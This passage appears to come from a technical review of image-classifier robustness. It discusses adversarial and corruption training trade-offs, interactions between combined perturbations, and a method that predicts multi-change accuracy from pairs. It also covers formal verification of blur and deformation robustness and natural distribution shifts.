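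*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for some of the losses. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise, or against adversarial noise, improves robustness to corruptions concentrated in the high frequencies but reduces it for low-frequency ones such as fog and reduced contrast. A network that learns to ignore fine detail must rely on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb. This fits the 4- and 6-point losses under colour attacks after training on noise and blur, which both hide fine detail. It doesn't obviously explain the smaller losses after geometric or weather training.

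Laugros, Caplier and Ospici found in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) that training on well-chosen common changes can help with unseen ones, but that robustness to common changes and robustness to adversarial noise are independent. In an extreme case from the experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, a network trained on all 24 changes had 0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 2 levels out of 255.

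### Does training on several families involve a trade-off?

Training on every family, the obvious remedy if robustness rarely transfers, can involve an unavoidable trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. In a simplified version of their model, a picture has one strong feature that usually gives the right label and many weak features that give it only in combination. An adversary who may change every value slightly can reverse all the weak features, so a classifier must rely on the strong one to be robust. But an adversary who may change one value a lot can reverse the strong feature, and resisting that change requires relying on the weak ones instead, so no classifier can be robust to both adversaries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks they trained against several attacks were less robust to each attack than networks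 trained against that attack alone.

Sehwag and colleagues report the opposite. They trained one network on all 24 changes, applying a randomly chosen one to each picture at each step. Its mean accuracy under attack was 50.0%, compared with 21.4% without such training, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. They conclude that the training objectives do not conflict. Their published gains allow a closer comparison between this network and the 24 specialist networks, each attacked with the change it was trained on.

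| Group (number of changes) | No special training | Specialist networks | One network, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (8) | 21.0% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| Noise (6) | 14.6% | 51.9% | 52.7% |
| Blur (5) | 28.8% | 55.5% | 57.0% |
| Colour (2) | 33.7% | 60.5% | 55.8% |
| Weather (3) | 15.7% | 53.4% | 48.6% |

(The paper's text assigns the first column to the ten-class subset, but only these figures reproduce the ImageNet mean of 21.4%.) The single network matches the specialists on noise and blur but trails them by 5 to 7 points on the other groups. Averaged over all 24 changes, it trails them by about 2.5 points, so there is a small trade-off here too.

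The two studies are therefore compatible, and their different adversaries explain much of the difference in results. Tramèr and Boneh's norm-ball attacks use gradients to choose the change to each value, whereas the worst of 50 random draws of Gaussian noise is little worse than typical noise. When Sehwag and colleagues added ℓ∞ attacks to the training mixture, accuracy against those attacks reached 64%, and robustness to the other changes fell by 1 to 5 points.

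The mean of 50.0% also assumes an adversary who must use the same kind of change on every picture. If two attacks each fool half of the pictures, but different halves, the mean accuracy is 50%, while an adversary who can choose either attack for each picture reduces accuracy to 0%. The starting point of 21.4% is unusually low because the baseline network was trained without any data augmentation, even the usual random cropping.

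### When two changes interact

Even a classifier that copes well with each change can fail when they occur together. Here are the accuracies of an invented classifier:

| | No rotation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90% | 85% |
| Noise | 85% | 60% |

Noise alone lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%, as does rotation alone, but both together lower it to 60%. If the two losses added up, accuracy would be 80%. The interaction is the difference between the actual and the additive result, 60 − 85 − 85 + 90 = −20 points.

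Two changes that do little harm separately can do much more harm together, even if nothing unusual happens inside the network. Suppose noise and rotation each reduce the lead of the correct class by 0.2, and together reduce it by 0.4. A picture with a lead of 0.3 is still classified correctly after either change, but not after both. If many pictures have leads between 0.2 and 0.4, accuracy falls only slightly under each change alone but sharply under both.

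A noise sweep and a rotation sweep measure only the first column and the first row of the table. Another classifier could have the same two accuracy curves and still score 80% in the last cell, so distinguishing the two classifiers requires testing noise and rotation together.

A full grid of combinations soon becomes too large to test. With five magnitudes per family plus zero, two families give 36 combinations, three give 216, four give 1,296 and ten give about 60 million. If the order of the changes matters, three families give 916 combinations instead of 216.

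### Pairs of changes in both orders

The order of changes can matter because one change may alter the effect of another. For example, rotating a noisy image smooths out some of the noise through interpolation, while noise added after the rotation keeps its full strength.

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, built 69 test sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images each. One set is unaltered, and the other 68 contain salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian noise or rotations of up to 60 degrees, mostly in pairs. They applied salt-and-pepper noise both before and after each of the other two changes. They also trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on nine small sets, some with paired changes.

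The published results are only summaries over all 69 test sets, so they show the effect of noise order in training, not in testing. The three networks averaged 89.8%, 82.2% and 91.2% when trained on pictures with Gaussian noise added first, and 89.7%, 82.0% and 89.8% with salt-and-pepper noise added first. Only the third network, VGG-19, shows a noticeable difference, and with 500 training pictures it could easily be chance.

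Dai and Berleant conclude that training on paired changes improves robustness, mainly because accuracy varies less between test sets. The standard deviation, as a share of mean accuracy, was 2.9% after training on clean pictures, 1.8% after training on single changes and 1.4% after training on pairs. But mean accuracy was highest after clean training, at 88.3%, compared with 87.4% after training on pairs. ResNet-50's accuracy became steadiest because it fell across the test sets, from 88.6% to 82.0%.

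The text also gives 89.57% as both the lowest and the highest accuracy after paired training. In the individual results, the lowest is about 85.4%, barely above the low of 85.0% after clean training. Both lows are surprisingly high for test sets with rotations of 60 degrees and heavy noise, given how poorly networks classified images with unfamiliar noise in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues.

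### Predicting combinations from pairs

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests changes only one at a time or in pairs, then predicts the results for larger combinations. With five magnitudes per family, this takes 91 tests instead of 216 for three families, and 171 instead of 1,296 for four. Each test measures average accuracy at one combination of settings, and the method does not search for the most harmful combination.

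The program records whether the classifier was right on each altered picture. It stops a test early once successive batches of 100 pictures give the same accuracy. It then trains a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees, that uses the severity levels to predict how likely the classifier is to be right. A user can ask for the average accuracy over a region, such as all combinations with strong blur and weak brightness changes.

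Arif and colleagues tested one language model and four image systems, one of which detects objects instead of classifying whole pictures. The last column shows how many runs of each network they saved with the first three changes.

| Pictures and network | First three changes | Fourth change | Clean accuracy | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | brightness, zoom, motion blur | shear | 98.4% | 73% |
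| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | contrast | 94.7% | 62% |
| Street scenes, YOLOv11 | shift, scaling, contrast | brightness | 82.2% | 73% |
| Traffic signs, CNN-SE | darkening, video-coding errors, blur | exposure | 97.6% | 83% |

The reported error is less than 7% for averages over groups of combinations. It reached 10.9 points in the region that matters most, where all three changes have a severity of at least 3, and the program had measured none of those 27 combinations. More than 90% of the errors for single combinations were below 10 points, but this count includes the 91 combinations used for training. If the larger errors all fell among the other 125, up to 17% of the predictions for those 125 could be off by more than 10 points.

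The choice of a random forest may contribute to this. Each tree predicts an average of accuracies in its training data, so the forest cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in that data. If the worst pair of changes leaves 40% accuracy and a third change cuts that to 10%, the forest will still predict at least 40%. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when three changes interact in ways that don't show up in any pair, and they suggest adding a few tests of three changes. They also tuned the forest on measured results for combinations of three changes, which a new user would not have.

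They also discuss a simpler prediction, multiplying the accuracies under single changes if the changes appear independent. This counts the clean errors twice. For the street scenes, two harmless changes would give a predicted accuracy of 0.822 × 0.822, or 68%, instead of 82%. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy corrects this.

Strong combinations of changes may also make images unrecognisable. Arif and colleagues estimate this damage by measuring how far the altered images differ statistically from the originals. On CIFAR-10, however, some images with the same score were recognisable and others were not, so a person still has to look at the images to judge whether low accuracy at high severities reflects a weakness in the classifier or unrecognisable images.

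### Certificates for combined changes

To certify a classifier against rotation and noise together, a proof has to cover the neighbourhood of every rotated image. Separate certificates for rotation and noise are not enough, because the noise certificate covers only the neighbourhood of the unrotated image. Smoothing can provide a combined proof if its certified radii are large enough. For example, if every rotated image lies within an ℓ2 distance of 0.30 of a sampled rotation, and each sampled rotation has a certified radius of 0.35, then the certificate also covers a further ℓ2 change of up to 0.05 to any rotated image.

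Few combinations have certificates at useful magnitudes. The main exception is brightness with contrast, where Li and colleagues' certificates cover changes of up to 40% in each on ImageNet. Certificates that involve geometric changes cover far less, such as rotations of up to 2 degrees with shear of up to 2% on CIFAR-10, or an ℓ2 change of only 0.05 on top of rotation and brightness.

### Blur, sharpening and camera shake

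Blur falls outside the four families. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. A small grid called a kernel holds the weights, and applying the kernel at every position is called convolution.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, make these weights linear in the magnitude, unlike those in DeepCert, by blending the original picture with a blurred one. Let z run from 0 (no change) to 1 (full blur). For a camera that shakes diagonally, the 3×3 kernel is

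| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | z/3 |
| 0 | 1 − 2z/3 | 0 |
| z/3 | 0 | 0 |

The weights always add up to 1, so the overall brightness stays the same. If B is the fully blurred picture, the new picture is x + z(B − x). The allowed pictures lie on a straight line between x and B, so a verifier needs only one extra linear layer with z as its input. It can then split the range of z, as with brightness.

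Brückner and Lomuscio tested a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that it classified correctly. The next table shows how many of these they proved safe. The verifier found counterexamples for all the others, so no case remained undecided.

| Change | Kernel 3×3, z up to 1 | 9×9, z up to 0.2 | 9×9, z up to 0.6 | 9×9, z up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even blur in all directions | 32 | 46 | 37 | 10 |
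| Horizontal or vertical shake (0°) | 42 | 45 | 34 | 19 |
| Diagonal shake (45°) | 40 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 46 | 43 | 40 |

An older method gives each pixel an interval from the darkest to the brightest value in its neighbourhood. This covers every kernel whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but the method proved none of these images robust, even for 3×3 kernels.

The direction of motion blur from camera shake can matter as much as its strength. On three small MNIST networks, with the strongest 9×9 blur, Brückner and Lomuscio proved 36 of 45 cases robust at 90° but only 13 at 135°.

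However, the blend only approximates real camera blur. Half-strength 9-pixel shake turns a single white pixel on black into a pixel of value 0.56 with a faint trail of 0.06, like a double exposure, whereas a real three-pixel shake would give three equal values of 0.33. A proof for the 9×9 kernel therefore does not cover smaller blurs. This difference may also explain why, at z up to 0.6, the network withstood even 9×9 blur on 37 pictures but 5×5 blur on only 35.

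### Changes that vary across the input

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, extends the idea to changes that vary by position. Their tool, VeriS, gives each position its own offset and multiplies all the offsets by one number z between 0 and 1. To get the new value at a position, it interpolates at the point the scaled offset leads to, giving a neighbour at distance k the weight max(0, 1 − |k|).

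These weights contain absolute values, which many verifiers handle badly. VeriS replaces |a| with the equivalent expression ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) and merges neighbouring linear layers. After these changes, existing verifiers solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%) within 60 seconds each, either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample. The problems include sound recordings and health data as well as images.

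Fixing the pattern of offsets and varying only its strength avoids the thousands of parameters of a free deformation, but the proof then covers only that pattern. In an image, the interpolation weights are piecewise linear in the strength only if every point moves along one axis, because for a diagonal movement bilinear interpolation multiplies a horizontal weight by a vertical one.

A second tool, VeriDou, combines blur with independent noise on each pixel. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) that checking each change separately misses failures that occur only when both are present. For motion blur alone, with a fixed pattern, the verifier proved 156 to 185 cases safe, depending on the angle. With noise added, it proved only 53 to 126 safe. Some drop was inevitable, since the combined set contains every picture in the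 blur set. But the verifier also found more counterexamples, so looser bounds cannot fully explain the drop.

### Photographs from new places

All these changes are synthetic, meaning they start from a picture already in the test set. A natural distribution shift comes from new photographs, for example of the same kinds of object in other rooms or from unusual angles. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to examine whether robustness to synthetic changes helps with such photographs.

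A classifier that does better on the standard test usually does better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, the accuracy on new photographs beyond what the standard score predicts. If classifiers that score 76% on the standard test usually score 64% on a new set, one of them that scores 67% on the new set has an effective robustness of 3 points. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied collections of pictures helped in some cases.

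*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) later qualified this. It found that training on artificially altered pictures can improve accuracy on real blurry photographs and on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, but that it did not help with changes of geographic location. This is plausible because artificial blur resembles real blur, while adding noise or rotating pictures does not show a network what shop fronts look like in another country.

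In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues grouped synthetic corruptions by whether robustness to one goes with robustness to another. They found that a benchmark predicts natural robustness better when it includes similar numbers of corruptions from many groups. A benchmark with ten kinds of noise and one colour change would mostly measure robustness to noise.

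Older benchmarks are harder to interpret for classifiers trained on billions of web pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such collections already contain blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect training on these corruptions rather than an ability to cope with unfamiliar ones. They designed six new distortions that are unlikely to occur in web pictures. These were difficult for current models, although the best models matched or beat the best human observers. The new distortions are still synthetic, so a developer who wants to know how well a classifier will work in a particular place also needs labelled photographs from that place.
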